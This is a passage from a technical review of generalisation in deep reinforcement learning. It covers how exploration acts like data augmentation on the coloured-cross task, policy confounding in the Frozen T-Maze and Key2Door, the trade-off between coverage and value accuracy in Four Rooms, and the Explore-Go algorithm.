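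### Grouping states by their best action

The columns of the table have a formal counterpart. A state abstraction is a function $g$ that sorts states into groups and treats all members of a group alike. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede and colleagues use one in which states may share a group only if they share their best action:

$$g(s) = g(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(s) = \pi^*(s')$$

Putting every state in its own group also meets this condition, but the useful grouping has as few groups as possible. On the cross, that gives four groups, one for each column. Each group has eight reachable states, two of which are on the best routes.

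Weltevrede and colleagues therefore expect generalisation to unreachable contexts to benefit especially from more states within the same group, because the network then has to give the same output despite the differences between them. In the table, these states are extra rows in each column. They interpret the corner-start grid as an example of adding columns, where the agent learns about kinds of states it would otherwise not have trained on. Exploration usually adds both rows and columns. The cross isolates the effect of adding rows because the best routes already fill part of every column.

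The right grouping depends on what the network outputs. A policy network can treat the northern tip and the inner cell below it alike, since down is best in both. A network that predicts Q-values can't, because moving down is worth 0.9 from the tip and 1 from the inner cell. It needs eight groups, one for each cell, with four reachable states in each. The argument still applies, but each reachable state now shares its group with three others instead of seven.

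### PPO on the cross

The experiment compares ordinary PPO with PPO combined with Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with pure exploration and trains the agent only on the steps that follow. On the cross, the exploration consists of up to 8 random moves. Both agents get 50,000 environment steps, including the exploratory ones. Weltevrede and colleagues averaged the results over 100 seeds. The policy network has three fully connected layers with 128, 64 and 32 units.

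A few random moves are enough to mix up colours and positions. Under the rules above, an agent that makes three random moves from a tip ends up in a different arm with probability 0.53, is still in its own arm with probability 0.33, and has already reached the goal with probability 0.14. The main agent therefore often takes over in a combination of colour and position that its best route from the original start would never produce.

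Ordinary PPO learned the training contexts almost perfectly but did not perform reliably on the white background. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly, but it eventually reached a similar training return and did significantly better on the white background. The slower learning is expected because a skilled agent needs at most two moves to finish an episode, so most of the steps went into exploration, from which the main agent did not learn.

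The return here is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal in time. The time limit is generous enough that an agent moving entirely at random would get there within 20 steps in about 84% of episodes. An agent that always moves in the same direction would succeed from one of the four starts, for a return of 0.25. So an agent that is merely undecided on a white background loses little return. An agent that scores well below 0.84 must be repeating wrong moves, much like the DQN agent of Ghosh and colleagues that kept guessing the same wrong label.

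Weltevrede and colleagues write that PPO "likely" overfitted to the background colour, and they only speculate that Explore-Go scores better because it trains on more varied states. Their caution is appropriate because the test measured returns, not what the networks responded to. Placing the trained agents at the southern tip on a blue background would be a more direct check. An agent that relies on colour would try to move down, into the wall, while one that relies on position would move up. Such mismatched states are reachable, and Explore-Go trains on them, so success there would not count as generalisation to unreachable contexts. But if ordinary PPO failed there, that would confirm that it had overfitted to the colour.

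### Why ordinary data augmentation works

The argument is persuasive largely because ordinary data augmentation works. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) gives a clear example from reinforcement learning. In its video game, a grey rectangle moves to the right and has to jump over an obstacle, which it clears only if it jumps from one exact distance. Varying the floor height and obstacle position gives 1,271 versions of the game. The agent trained on six of them and solved all six, but it solved only 36 of the other 1,265.

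The researchers then placed the game image at a new random position inside a larger black image for each episode. With this change, the agent solved up to 1,263 of the 1,265 unseen versions. It could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which had never occurred in training.

Researchers have several explanations for effects like this. Weltevrede and colleagues mention three, and all of them fit the jumping game.

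One explanation is that the network learns to be invariant to the change that produces each copy. A copy and its original share the same target, so the network can fit both well only by giving nearly the same output for both. In the jumping game, each copy shifts the whole image, so the agent learns to ignore such shifts.

Another explanation, which Weltevrede and colleagues trace to Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), is that augmentation changes which features the network learns. The agent can use the screen coordinates to solve the six training versions perfectly in several ways. It can compute its distance from the obstacle, or it can recognise each version by the obstacle's position and memorise where on the screen to jump. Only the first method works in new versions. Random shifts make memorised screen positions unreliable, though they don't make the distance any easier to compute.

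The third explanation is regularisation, which means discouraging a network from reacting strongly to its inputs without good reason. For random noise this is an old result by Bishop (1995), and the linear case takes one line. Let a model predict $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$ with target $y$, and add independent noise $\eta$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ to every input. The expected squared error is then

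$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot(x+\eta) - y)^2\right] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, even though the training objective contains no explicit penalty. Repainting the cross is a special kind of noise because it changes all background cells together. For a linear model, this penalises the sum of the weights on those cells, and therefore the model's response to the overall colour. The model can still respond to a single cell that differs from the rest, which is how the agent's position appears in the image.

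The three explanations lead to the same prediction on the cross, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ in larger environments, where exploration rarely produces an exact copy of a state with one irrelevant feature changed. Inexact copies might be of little use if augmentation only teaches exact invariances, but they could still help if it also works as regularisation.

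For this reason, Weltevrede and colleagues (2026) point to augmentations that don't match the data at all. Random crops, mixtures of features from different examples, and random convolutions, which pass an image through a filter with arbitrary weights, have all improved generalisation. So have augmentations applied to only some of a dataset's classes. They cite Geiping and colleagues (2023), among others, for the mismatched kind. Based on these results, they expect the benefits on the cross to extend to more complex environments.

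This is an argument by analogy, and it leaves open which extra states help and how much. Corrado and Hanna (2023), who study ordinary augmentation in tasks with sparse rewards, note that it also isn't well understood when a particular augmentation strategy will let an agent learn from less data. There are also ways to make a network ignore what is irrelevant without changing the data. Existing methods typically add another training objective, while Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, change the network's architecture and ask whether training it to maximise reward is then enough.

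### Why a network might prefer colour

The perfect correlation between colour and the right action can't fully explain why ordinary PPO fails. Position is just as well correlated, and an agent that had learned to use position would have passed the test, so something else must make the network more likely to learn to use colour.

The image is a plausible cause. It has 25 cells with three colour channels each, or 75 numbers. The background fills 23 cells, while the agent's position shows in only one. We can estimate the effect of this imbalance with a linear model trained by gradient descent. When a gradient step changes the model's output for one image, its output for a second image shifts in proportion to the dot product of the two images.

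Suppose the model learns to move down from one blue image. That image's dot product with itself is 23.5, of which the background contributes 23 and the agent and the goal contribute 0.25 each. Its dot product with another blue image, where the agent is in a different cell, is 22.25. With a green image where the agent is in the same cell, it is 0.5. What the model learns from the first image therefore carries over at 95% strength to every other blue image, but at only about 2% to the green image with the agent in the same position. As a result, a model of this kind learns to use the background colour long before it learns to use the agent's position.

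These percentages don't apply directly to PPO's network, which has several layers and isn't linear, but they suggest that the result depends on how the designers drew the cross. If the colour had appeared only in a small mark in one corner, the correlation would still have been perfect, but position would have been far easier to learn relative to colour. Ordinary PPO might then have passed the test, leaving little for exploration to improve.

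The effect should therefore vary with the network as well as the environment. Weltevrede and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in Four Rooms, where exploration helped a smaller network less. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, might also respond to the cross differently from the fully connected one. We can find the available shortcuts by counting correlations in the training data, but we can't predict from those counts which one a given network will learn.

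### Why white can still go wrong

Under premise 4, good behaviour becomes more likely but is not guaranteed. Suppose a policy makes the right move in all 32 reachable states, but moves up whenever the red and green channels of the background are both fully on. This never happens in training, because blue, green, red and magenta each have at least one of those channels off. On a white background both are fully on, so the policy always moves up and fails from three of the four starts.

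A milder failure is also possible. A network that still makes some use of colour might treat white like magenta, because white differs from magenta in one channel and from each of the other colours in two. The copies reduce what the network can gain from using colour, but training never penalises its response to white.

Weltevrede and colleagues still argue for training on as many reachable states as possible, because they see no better choice when the test contexts are unknown.

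An unsuccessful method in the study by Tachet des Combes and colleagues shows the same difficulty. They trained a second network to recognise which version of the jumping game the agent was playing from the output of one of the agent's hidden layers, and rewarded the agent for making this impossible. The agent learned to hide the version and still solved all six training games, but it did no better than the baseline on new ones. Its features still didn't capture the distance from the obstacle in a way that carried over to new games. Removing a misleading feature helps only if the network then learns the right one.

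### When exploration can supply the copies

Premise 2 requires the irrelevant feature to vary among reachable states that have the same best action. The cross meets this requirement by design, through its four colours and the shortcuts.

If blue were the only training colour, the agent would see only blue even if it visited all eight cells, so it would have no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant. The variation in colour comes from the training contexts, and exploration only spreads it over the positions. With four contexts, exploration can raise the number of colours in which the agent sees each cell from one to at most four. A programmer who repaints the images can use any number of colours, including white.

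The variation also has to be independent of the best action. If each arm had its own colour that stayed the same in all contexts, colour would predict the best action in every reachable state, and no amount of exploration would change that. An agent that relied on colour would still fail when tested with differently coloured arms.

The jumping game shows that exploration may have little to offer. The agent's actions have no effect while it is in the air, and on the ground there is only one spot in each version where it has to jump. The six training versions therefore contain six states where it has to jump, and its best routes already pass through all of them. Exploration can add crashes and badly timed jumps, but it can't add another state where the agent has to jump. It also can't move the floor or the obstacle. The random shifts that worked so well had to come from the researchers, who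 already knew that the position of the image on the screen didn't matter.

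## How an agent's own habits create misleading correlations

The designers of the coloured cross built a misleading correlation into its starting positions. An agent can also create one by itself in an environment that had none. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). An agent that always acts the same way sees only the states its routine leads to. In those states, some features predict the reward or the next state without causing either. A network that relies on such features makes mistakes when something forces the agent off its usual path.

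### A maze with a signal at the entrance

In the Frozen T-Maze environment, the agent starts at the left end of a maze and has to reach one of two goals at the right end, one green and one purple. The agent sees its location at every step, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal's colour, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so the agent can remember the signal.

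On a green signal, the trained agent moves up and follows an upper path to the green goal. On a purple signal, it moves down and follows a lower path to the purple goal. Other routes are just as short, but once the agent has settled on two that don't overlap, its location shows which signal it saw. The rule "on the upper path, head for the green goal" then works as well as any rule that uses the signal, so the network can discard the signal after the first step. If the agent wandered at random, its location would not depend on the signal, and it would have to remember the colour until the end.

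The agent's behaviour, not the maze, connects the upper path with green. The signal determines the agent's first move and that move determines the path, so the connection lasts only as long as the agent responds to the signal in the same way.

The test adds a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. Suppose the signal was green and the agent slips to the lower path. It can still reach the green goal if it remembers the signal, but if it relies on its location, it continues to the purple goal and gets a reward of −1 instead of 1.

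Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents without ice and tested them regularly with it, averaging over 10 seeds. At first, the return on ice rose along with the training return. It then fell as the agents committed to fixed routes, although they still did well in the original maze. So the agents had learned to cope with the ice, then lost this ability through further training.

The researchers also checked directly whether the agents had stopped using the signal. They gave the network the same ten past observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities differed. Before training, the signal made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect at the top right of the maze. This effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000, while the effect at the starting location kept growing. The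 cross experiment had no such direct check.

### The formal definition

Suau and colleagues describe a state as a list of variables. In the maze, the list contains every signal, location and action so far. A state representation $\Phi$ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict what happens next, in every state and for every action:

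$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a)$$

A Markov representation is minimal if these equations would no longer hold after dropping any of its variables. In the maze, a minimal representation keeps the initial signal $x_0$ and the current location $l_t$.

A $\pi$-Markov representation has to satisfy the equations only in the states that policy $\pi$ visits, and only for the actions it takes there, which can be much easier. An agent that always stays put needs no variables, because its location and reward never change. For the optimal policy in the maze, $l_t$ alone is enough from the first step onwards.

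A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward in those states that $\pi$ actually visits. The do-operator comes from causal inference and stands for setting a variable by intervention. The right side therefore covers every state with the same values of the kept variables, whether or not the agent ever goes there. Under the optimal policy, an agent at the green goal always gets 1. If we placed the agent there by hand, it would get 1 or −1 depending on the signal.

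Suau and colleagues prove that if a $\pi$-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, then $\pi$ confounds it. Without confounding, the equations that make the smaller representation $\pi$-Markov would hold in all states, not just the visited ones. The smaller representation would then be Markov, which contradicts the minimality of the larger one.

A habit can also lead an agent to rely on variables that the task doesn't require. In another example, the agent has to cross a grid along a fixed route and sees both its location and a clock. Since it always takes the same steps, it can infer its location from the time and choose every action by the clock. This example follows a finding by Song and colleagues (2020), whose agents used game timers and background clouds as cues. The grid example is closer to the coloured cross than the maze is, because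 the network relies on something irrelevant rather than just forgetting something relevant.

These results show that a shortcut is available. Whether a network learns to use it depends on the network and the training algorithm, so experiments are needed to test this.

### When the habit forms

Suau and colleagues tested two more environments. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. It sees only its location, so it has to remember whether it has been to the key. In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid of seven columns and two rows, and its best route stays in the top row. It sees everything it needs, so forgetting past observations can't explain a failure there.

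| Environment | What the agent can stop using | Change in the test | Did random actions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The initial signal | Ice moves the agent to the other path | Yes |
| Key2Door | Past locations, which show whether it has the key | The agent starts near the door | No |
| Diversion | The input that gives its row | A diversion sends it to the bottom row | Yes |

In all three, PPO's test return rose and then fell, as it had on the ice. DQN performed optimally in both the original and the changed versions, and kept doing so long after settling on an optimal policy. This difference fits the explanation, because DQN's replay buffer still holds data from earlier policies.

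Changing the size of the buffer tests this more directly, because the algorithm stays the same. DQN's exploration rate fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps, so a buffer of 100,000 transitions keeps the earliest random moves until step 100,000, while one of 10,000 has lost all exploratory data by step 30,000. With the smaller buffer, DQN's return on the ice declined, as PPO's had. When the researchers kept the exploration rate at 0.1 instead of letting it reach 0, DQN coped with the ice even with the smaller buffer. PPO also coped when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones.

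Neither kind of randomness helped in Key2Door, and figures from a later version of that environment suggest why. In this version, described in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), the corridor has cells 0 to 6, and the agent can move only left or right. An agent that moves entirely at random already has the key in 83.2% of its visits to cell 6, next to the door. Replacing 20% of a perfect agent's actions with random ones means it picks the best action 90% of the time, because half of the random moves are correct by chance. This agent makes many small detours, but it arrives at cell 6 without the key less than once in a thousand visits, so it almost never experiences the one situation that would show it that the key matters.

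Adding more noise is not always an option. Suau and colleagues point out that too much noise changes which policy is best, and that exploration can be dangerous where safety is critical.

### Giving rare experiences more weight

Suau went on to argue that the weight of each experience matters as well as the variety of the data. Policy gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely in proportion to some measure of how good it was. This measure can be the Q-value, but it is usually the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which compares the action with what the agent would get on average. When a representation $\Phi$ lumps several states together, the average runs over all of them, and the advantage becomes

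$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr)$$

Here $P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the share of this state-action pair among all the data that look the same under $\Phi$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average Q-value of the other pairs in that data. The factor in front approaches 0 as the pair becomes more common.

At cell 6 in Key2Door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the agent trains on Q-values, every routine success has a weight of 1, while a failed attempt without the key has a weight of 0, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent picks the best action 90% of the time and its representation contains only its location, the advantages are 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. Training on advantages therefore gives the rare failure far more influence than any single success.

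In experiments with 10 seeds per condition, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the changed versions of all three environments, while those trained on Q-values did poorly. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, gave similar results.

This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which PPO failed although it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes the failure to normalisation, which most PPO implementations use to rescale advantages to the same spread in every batch. If a batch contains only routine successes, normalisation turns their tiny advantages into large updates. In the changed Key2Door, PPO did well without normalisation and poorly with it. However, the later study does not exactly repeat the earlier one, because it also used a learning rate four times as high and, in the maze, a step penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

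If Suau is right, some of PPO's failure came from a common implementation choice rather than from on-policy learning itself. The experiments don't fully separate the effect of weighting from the effect of more varied data, though. In the maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on a single path per signal, while those trained on advantages kept using many. Their data therefore stayed more varied, which could explain part of the gain. Larger batches, which are more likely to include rare experiences, helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the maze. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and weighting can't make up for a state that is missing from the data.

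### A habit that blocks improvement

Policy confounding can also harm the agent in the training environment itself. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) give an example of what they call a confounding policy update. With numbers filled in, the agent moves from its starting state to $s_2$ with probability 0.9 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.1. Because it nearly always takes action $a_1$, the two states look equally valuable, and its network represents them as one. The other action, $a_2$, gives a reward of 2 in $s_2$ but −20 in $s_3$.

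Now the agent tries $a_2$ a few times, happens to be in $s_2$ each time, and decides to always take $a_2$. Because the network can't tell the states apart, the agent takes $a_2$ in both, and the expected reward from this step is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$, which is worse than with its old habit. The agent needed to separate the two states before it changed its policy, but the data from its old policy gave it no reason to.

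Delgrange and colleagues address this by changing the policy in small steps. Each update can multiply an action's probability only by a factor between $2 - C$ and $C$, with $C$ between 1 and 2. The agent also learns to predict rewards and transitions, which helps its network distinguish states that differ in value. Unlike exploration, which broadens the data by taking the agent away from its habits, this method limits how quickly those habits can change. It still depends on broad data, because the proof that the policy converges to the best one assumes that training samples every state. The algorithm matched or beat PPO on 57 Atari games, but that benchmark does not test how it performs in new contexts.

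### Off the usual path, but often still reachable

In both policy confounding and the data augmentation argument, agents generalise poorly because their training data is too narrow to show which features matter. Suau cites the 2024 work of Weltevrede and colleagues as evidence of policy confounding. The two lines of work share an author, Spaan, so they are not fully independent, but they test different abilities.

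Suau and colleagues study out-of-trajectory generalisation, the ability to cope with unfamiliar paths through the same environment. In their example, an office robot has learned to fetch coffee and to make copies. When the direct corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room, which it had previously entered only to make copies, and comes back with a copy instead of coffee. Driving on a wet floor or fetching a glass of water would be a different problem, since the robot has experienced neither.

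The path through the printer room was available during training, but whether the new situation is reachable also depends on what the robot sees. If it sees a floor plan with the blocked corridor marked, every state is new, as when the owner of the cleaning robot moves the furniture. If it sees only its location and its order, it could have met the same states before. The same is true in the maze and Diversion, where the agent sees neither the ice nor the diversion. Suau and colleagues stress that the paths the ice forces on the agent are also possible in the original maze.

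A lookup table could therefore pass the ice test. Policy confounding does not affect tables because each state has its own entry, and the entry for "green signal, lower path" does not change when the agent stops going there. But the same table would have no entries for the white background of the cross. DQN's success on the ice shows that varied data can keep a network from forgetting a distinction it has already learned. This supports the claim that narrow behaviour creates misleading correlations and that more varied data remove them. It is much weaker evidence that the network will then handle a feature value it has never seen, as Weltevrede and colleagues need it to.

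Key2Door comes closer to that case. In the original version, the agent's state is the list of cells it has been in. Every training episode starts at the left end, so no behaviour can produce a list that begins near the door, and the test context is strictly unreachable. DQN with the large buffer still solved it, but the test list may not have been very new to the network, because an agent that walks past the key and on to the door produces a similar one. In the later version, the agent can see whether it has the key, so the same starting position becomes reachable.

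## Four Rooms: more states in the data, less accurate values

The data augmentation argument assumes that the agent trains on its extra states with correct targets. But an exploring agent has to learn for itself what is best in each state, and it may get this wrong. Weltevrede and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Four Rooms, the grid world from the 2023 study on diverse replay, because they could compute the correct value of every state there. They found that extra states can improve an agent's results in new contexts while making its values less accurate.

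### Doorways, goals and 200 contexts

The agent has the same three actions as in the 2023 study and again sees the whole grid. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and each episode times out after 100 steps. The standard version of the environment reduces the reward for slower routes, but this one does not, so the average return is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal in time.

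As before, a context sets the agent's starting position and direction, the goal, and the doorways. The image shows where the agent is now but not where it started. The agent doesn't need to know its starting position, since that has no effect on what happens next.

The agent can't move the goal or the doorways, so a test context is reachable only if some training context has both the same goal and the same doorways. A test context with the doorways of one training context and the goal of another is unreachable unless a third training context combines them.

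The agents trained on 200 contexts, five times as many as in the 2023 study. The researchers tested them on 200 doorway arrangements absent from training, each with a new goal and a new starting position and direction. In 2023, Weltevrede and colleagues kept the training goals and changed only the doorways and the agent's start. The newer test is broader, but its score can't show whether a failing agent has trouble with the doorways, the goal or both.

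### Measuring coverage and value error

If the rooms are 3×3, as they were in 2023, the grid has 40 free cells including the doorways. Leaving out the goal and counting four directions per cell gives 156 states for each combination of doorways and goal, or 31,200 reachable states across 200 different combinations. A computer can easily list them and find the shortest route from each. From a state $n$ actions away from the goal, the best possible return is $\gamma^{n-1}$. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this is 0.91 for ten actions and 0.83 for twenty.

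The full list allows exact measurements that would be impossible in Procgen. One is the share of all reachable state-action pairs that the agent has tried at any point in training. Another is the agent's current coverage, which is the share of reachable states now in the replay buffer. Because the buffer holds 500,000 transitions and training lasts eight million steps, an agent may have tried nearly every pair and still be training on a small part of them.

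The remaining measurement is the value error, the average gap between the learned value and the optimal one:

$$\text{value error} = \frac{1}{|S_r|}\sum_{s \in S_r} \left|\, \max_a Q_\theta(s,a) - V^*(s) \,\right|$$

Here $Q_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $V^*$ is the optimal value. The paper defines the measure in words and doesn't specify whether the gap is absolute or squared, so the absolute value in the formula is an assumption. The paper also prints "argmax", which must be an error for "max", since argmax would give an action instead of a value.

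Errors that look small can be large relative to the range of optimal values in this environment. If no state is more than 20 actions from the goal, all optimal values lie between 0.83 and 1. A network that predicted 0.91 for every state would then never be off by more than 0.09, despite having learned nothing about how to reach the goal.

The value error also doesn't measure how well the agent acts. A network that halved every value would have a large error but still rank the actions correctly. But small errors can change the agent's choice, because good and bad actions have similar values here. Turning the wrong way adds two actions, the turn and another to undo it, which lowers the value by only about 2%. An error of that size can make the agent turn the wrong way if it affects one action and not the others.

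### Adding random transitions to the buffer

The baseline is a DQN agent that soon runs short of varied data. Its probability of acting at random falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps. By step 1.5 million, the buffer has discarded all data from those steps. After that, variety comes only from the 1% of random actions and a novelty bonus. The agent gets the bonus the first time it takes a given action in a given state within an episode, and the bonus shrinks the more often the agent has taken that action in that state during training.

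The agent learns separate values for the reward and the bonus, and adds them only when it chooses an action. The bonus therefore can't directly distort the reward values that enter the value error. The researchers tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 in combination with other settings. They chose the combination that did best on a separate set of unreachable contexts, and it had a weight of 0.01. The baseline explores little because the stronger bonuses they tried did not lead to better generalisation.

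Weltevrede and colleagues added a small fraction of random transitions from the training contexts to this agent's buffer, though they don't state how small. This is a more direct intervention than the one in the 2023 study, where the researchers changed how long the agent acted at random. Here they changed the data the network trains on without changing the agent's exploration settings.

Over 20 seeds, the training return stayed virtually unchanged, while the return in unreachable contexts rose slightly and the value error also rose. The paper plots these results as curves, with the value error on a logarithmic scale marked at 0.01 and 0.1. The direction of each change is clear, but the sizes are not given in the text.

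The higher value error is surprising because the average covers all reachable states, including those the baseline rarely or never trains on. One would expect training on some of these states to make the values more accurate. Apparently, the values the network extrapolated to unfamiliar states from its usual routes were more accurate than those it learned from the additional data.

### Why exploratory data gives wrong targets

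The reason is that a transition contains only one step's reward. In Four Rooms, that reward is 0 unless the step reaches the goal, so nearly all the information in a value target comes from the network's own estimate for the next state. If the network has never trained on the right action there, the estimate may be far off.

Suppose, for example, that a corridor has three states, A, B and C, with the goal just beyond C. Reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the true values are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A. Suppose also that the buffer contains a step from A to B but none from B to C. If the network's highest estimate at B is 0.3, the target for A is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, a third of its true value. If the highest estimate at B is 1.2, the target for A is 1.08, which is more than the maximum possible return of 1.

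DQN uses the largest estimate at B, so an overestimate for any action, not just the one that leads to the goal, can make the target too high. Even if the value of moving right is correctly estimated at 0.9, a single untried action with an estimate of 1.2 gives a target of 1.08. An underestimate makes the target too low only if it belongs to the best action and no other action's estimate is high enough to compensate.

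An agent that acts on its own value estimates tends to correct the ones that are too high. If it is at B and estimates that moving right is worth 1.2, it moves right and arrives at C. The new transition gives a target of 0.9, which brings the estimate down. The next time the network trains on the step from A to B, the target for A is close to 0.81. A random transition that ends at B may not lead to this correction, because the agent may never act from B. Estimates that are too low are harder to correct even if the agent passes through B, because they lead it to choose other actions.

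Weltevrede and colleagues explain that to learn the value of a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent needs the value of the action its policy would take in $s'$. To estimate that value accurately, it has to see what the action leads to, but exploration often takes a different action. Even when exploration takes the policy's action, the target for that action depends on the next state, where the same problem can arise. They cite Levine and colleagues (2020) as saying that wrong targets are a common problem when agents learn from off-policy data.

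The chain only has to reach a route that the agent knows well, where the values are accurate, rather than the goal itself. A state one step off such a route may therefore get a good target, while a state ten steps away depends on ten links. If the buffer contained each link with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would contain all ten only 35% of the time. The network may still estimate the value correctly from similar states when a link is missing, but the risk of an error grows with distance.

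Discounting does little to weaken these errors in Four Rooms. In the corridor, an error at B shrinks by 10% on its way to A. An error 20 steps ahead would shrink to 12% of its original size with a discount factor of 0.9, but only to 82% with a factor of 0.99.

DQN computes its targets with a separate copy of the network that follows the main one slowly. In these experiments, the copy's weights moved 5% of the way towards the main network's weights at each update. This keeps the targets from changing too quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

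If the buffer contained every action in every reachable state, no links would be missing and this source of error would disappear. Coverage and accuracy conflict mainly when exploration adds many states without the steps that lead on from them, as a small number of random transitions does.

### When wrong labels still help

The extra states still help when some of their targets are wrong. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that on the coloured cross, an agent might learn the wrong action in some of these states and still stop relying on the background colour.

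The table of 32 states lets us check this. Suppose the agent trains on the right action in the eight states on its best routes. In six of the 24 extra states, it trains on a wrong action, each of the three wrong ones being equally likely. A rule based on position then matches 26 of the 32 states. The colour rule matches the eight best-route states plus, on average, two of the six with wrong labels, or 10 in total. More generally, if a share $w$ of the extra states has wrong labels, the two rules match

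$$\text{position: } 32 - 24w, \qquad \text{colour: } 8 + 8w$$

Position remains the better predictor until $w$ reaches three quarters, where the labels of the extra states are no better than random guesses.

But neither rule fits all 32 states. To fit the six wrong labels too, the network has to learn exceptions, such as "move up at the northern tip if the background is green". Each exception depends on a combination of colour and position that has no bearing on the right action outside the training data. These are the new spurious correlations that Weltevrede and colleagues expect wrong targets to create. Exceptions can also affect new contexts. For example, a network that treats white somewhat like magenta may repeat on white the mistakes it learned on magenta.

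The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated to colour, which may be too optimistic. The wrong targets come from the network's own estimates, and a network that already relies on colour may make errors that follow the colour rule. If every wrong label is the action that the colour rule predicts, such as "down" in a blue state, the colour rule matches $8 + 24w$ states. It then matches as many states as position does when half of the extra labels are wrong. With such errors, exploration would partly restore the correlation between colour and action that it should remove.

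Even errors that leave the best action unchanged can harm a network that predicts values. On the cross, colour doesn't help to predict the correct values. But if the target at the northern tip is an accurate 0.9 on blue and a mistaken 0.5 on green, the network has to use the background colour to fit both numbers. This is true even if moving down still has the highest value in both cases.

### Why the balance differs between environments

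Weltevrede and colleagues say that whether the extra states help more than the wrong targets hurt depends on the environment's input features. They give no rule for predicting the result, but the cross example suggests that one factor is how prominent the misleading feature is. The background colour dominates the input there, so breaking its link with the best action helps a lot, even if a few labels are wrong. If the misleading feature were less prominent, the harm from the wrong targets could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra states.

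The effect of a wrong target also depends on how the error spreads to other states. In Four Rooms, two images with the agent in neighbouring cells are nearly identical, so an update that raises the value of one will usually raise the other's. The error may stay within one arrangement of doorways or spread to all arrangements that look similar. Wrong targets should also do more harm in an environment with long routes and rare rewards than in the cross, where every tip is two moves from the goal.

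In the experiment with random transitions, the benefits slightly outweighed the harm, but the balance can differ even within Four Rooms. Adding exploratory data to the buffer of an agent trained with Explore-Go raised the value error again, but this time the test return fell.

### Separating coverage from accuracy

The random transitions changed both the agent's coverage and its value error, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Because test return rose along with value error, the results are also consistent with inaccurate values doing no harm. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not fully isolate or prove" the trade-off. The contributions listed in an earlier version of the paper, *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), included a demonstration that wider coverage with accurate values improves generalisation further.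 The 2026 version only proposes this in its list of contributions, although its abstract still uses the word "demonstrate".

Four Rooms would allow a more direct test, which the paper doesn't include. Because the optimal values are known, the researchers could have trained two agents with the same added random transitions, one using its own network's targets and the other using the correct ones. Both agents would train on the same states, at least at first, so a difference in their test returns would show how much the wrong targets affect generalisation. The correct targets wouldn't necessarily give higher returns, because some researchers argue that learning accurate values can itself make a network overfit to its training contexts.

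The evidence that accuracy matters is indirect. Explore-Go, which lets the agent act normally from the states it reaches by exploring, had more accurate values and better test returns than TEE, even though TEE tried more of the possible actions.

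## Explore-Go: exploring before each training episode

An agent can keep the extra states and avoid most of the wrong targets if it explores first and learns afterwards. Explore-Go, which Weltevrede and colleagues combined with PPO on the coloured cross, works this way.

### The algorithm

The user sets a maximum exploration length, $K$. Each training episode then has four stages:

1. Draw a whole number $k$ between 0 and $K$, with every value equally likely.
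2. Start in a training context as usual and follow an exploration policy for $k$ steps, without regard to reward.
3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode. The main agent takes over and acts as it normally would, including any exploration of its own, until the episode ends.
4. Train the main agent only on the steps from stage 3.

An agent that remembers past observations also clears its memory at the handover, as if the episode had started there. In the published pseudo-code, if exploration ends the episode, for example by reaching the goal by chance, the program draws a new $k$ and starts again, and the ended episode adds nothing to the training data. Test episodes have no exploration phase.

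Weltevrede and colleagues vary the length of the exploration phase to spread the new starting states more evenly. With $K = 50$, only about one episode in 51 starts training from the original starting state, and the others start after up to 50 steps of exploration. The method needs no list of reachable states, because any state that exploration leads to is reachable by definition.

Each new starting state is effectively an additional training context. In Four Rooms with 3×3 rooms, 200 training contexts could grow to as many as 31,200, but these would still include at most 200 combinations of doorways and goal.

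### Why it suits on-policy methods

PPO is on-policy, so it can't learn from collectors that act by other rules, such as those in TEE.

Explore-Go avoids the problem because the main agent chooses every action it trains on. Only the place where it begins has changed. If $\pi_{PE}$ is the exploration policy and $s_k$ is the state after $k$ exploratory steps from a training start, the main agent's starting states follow the distribution

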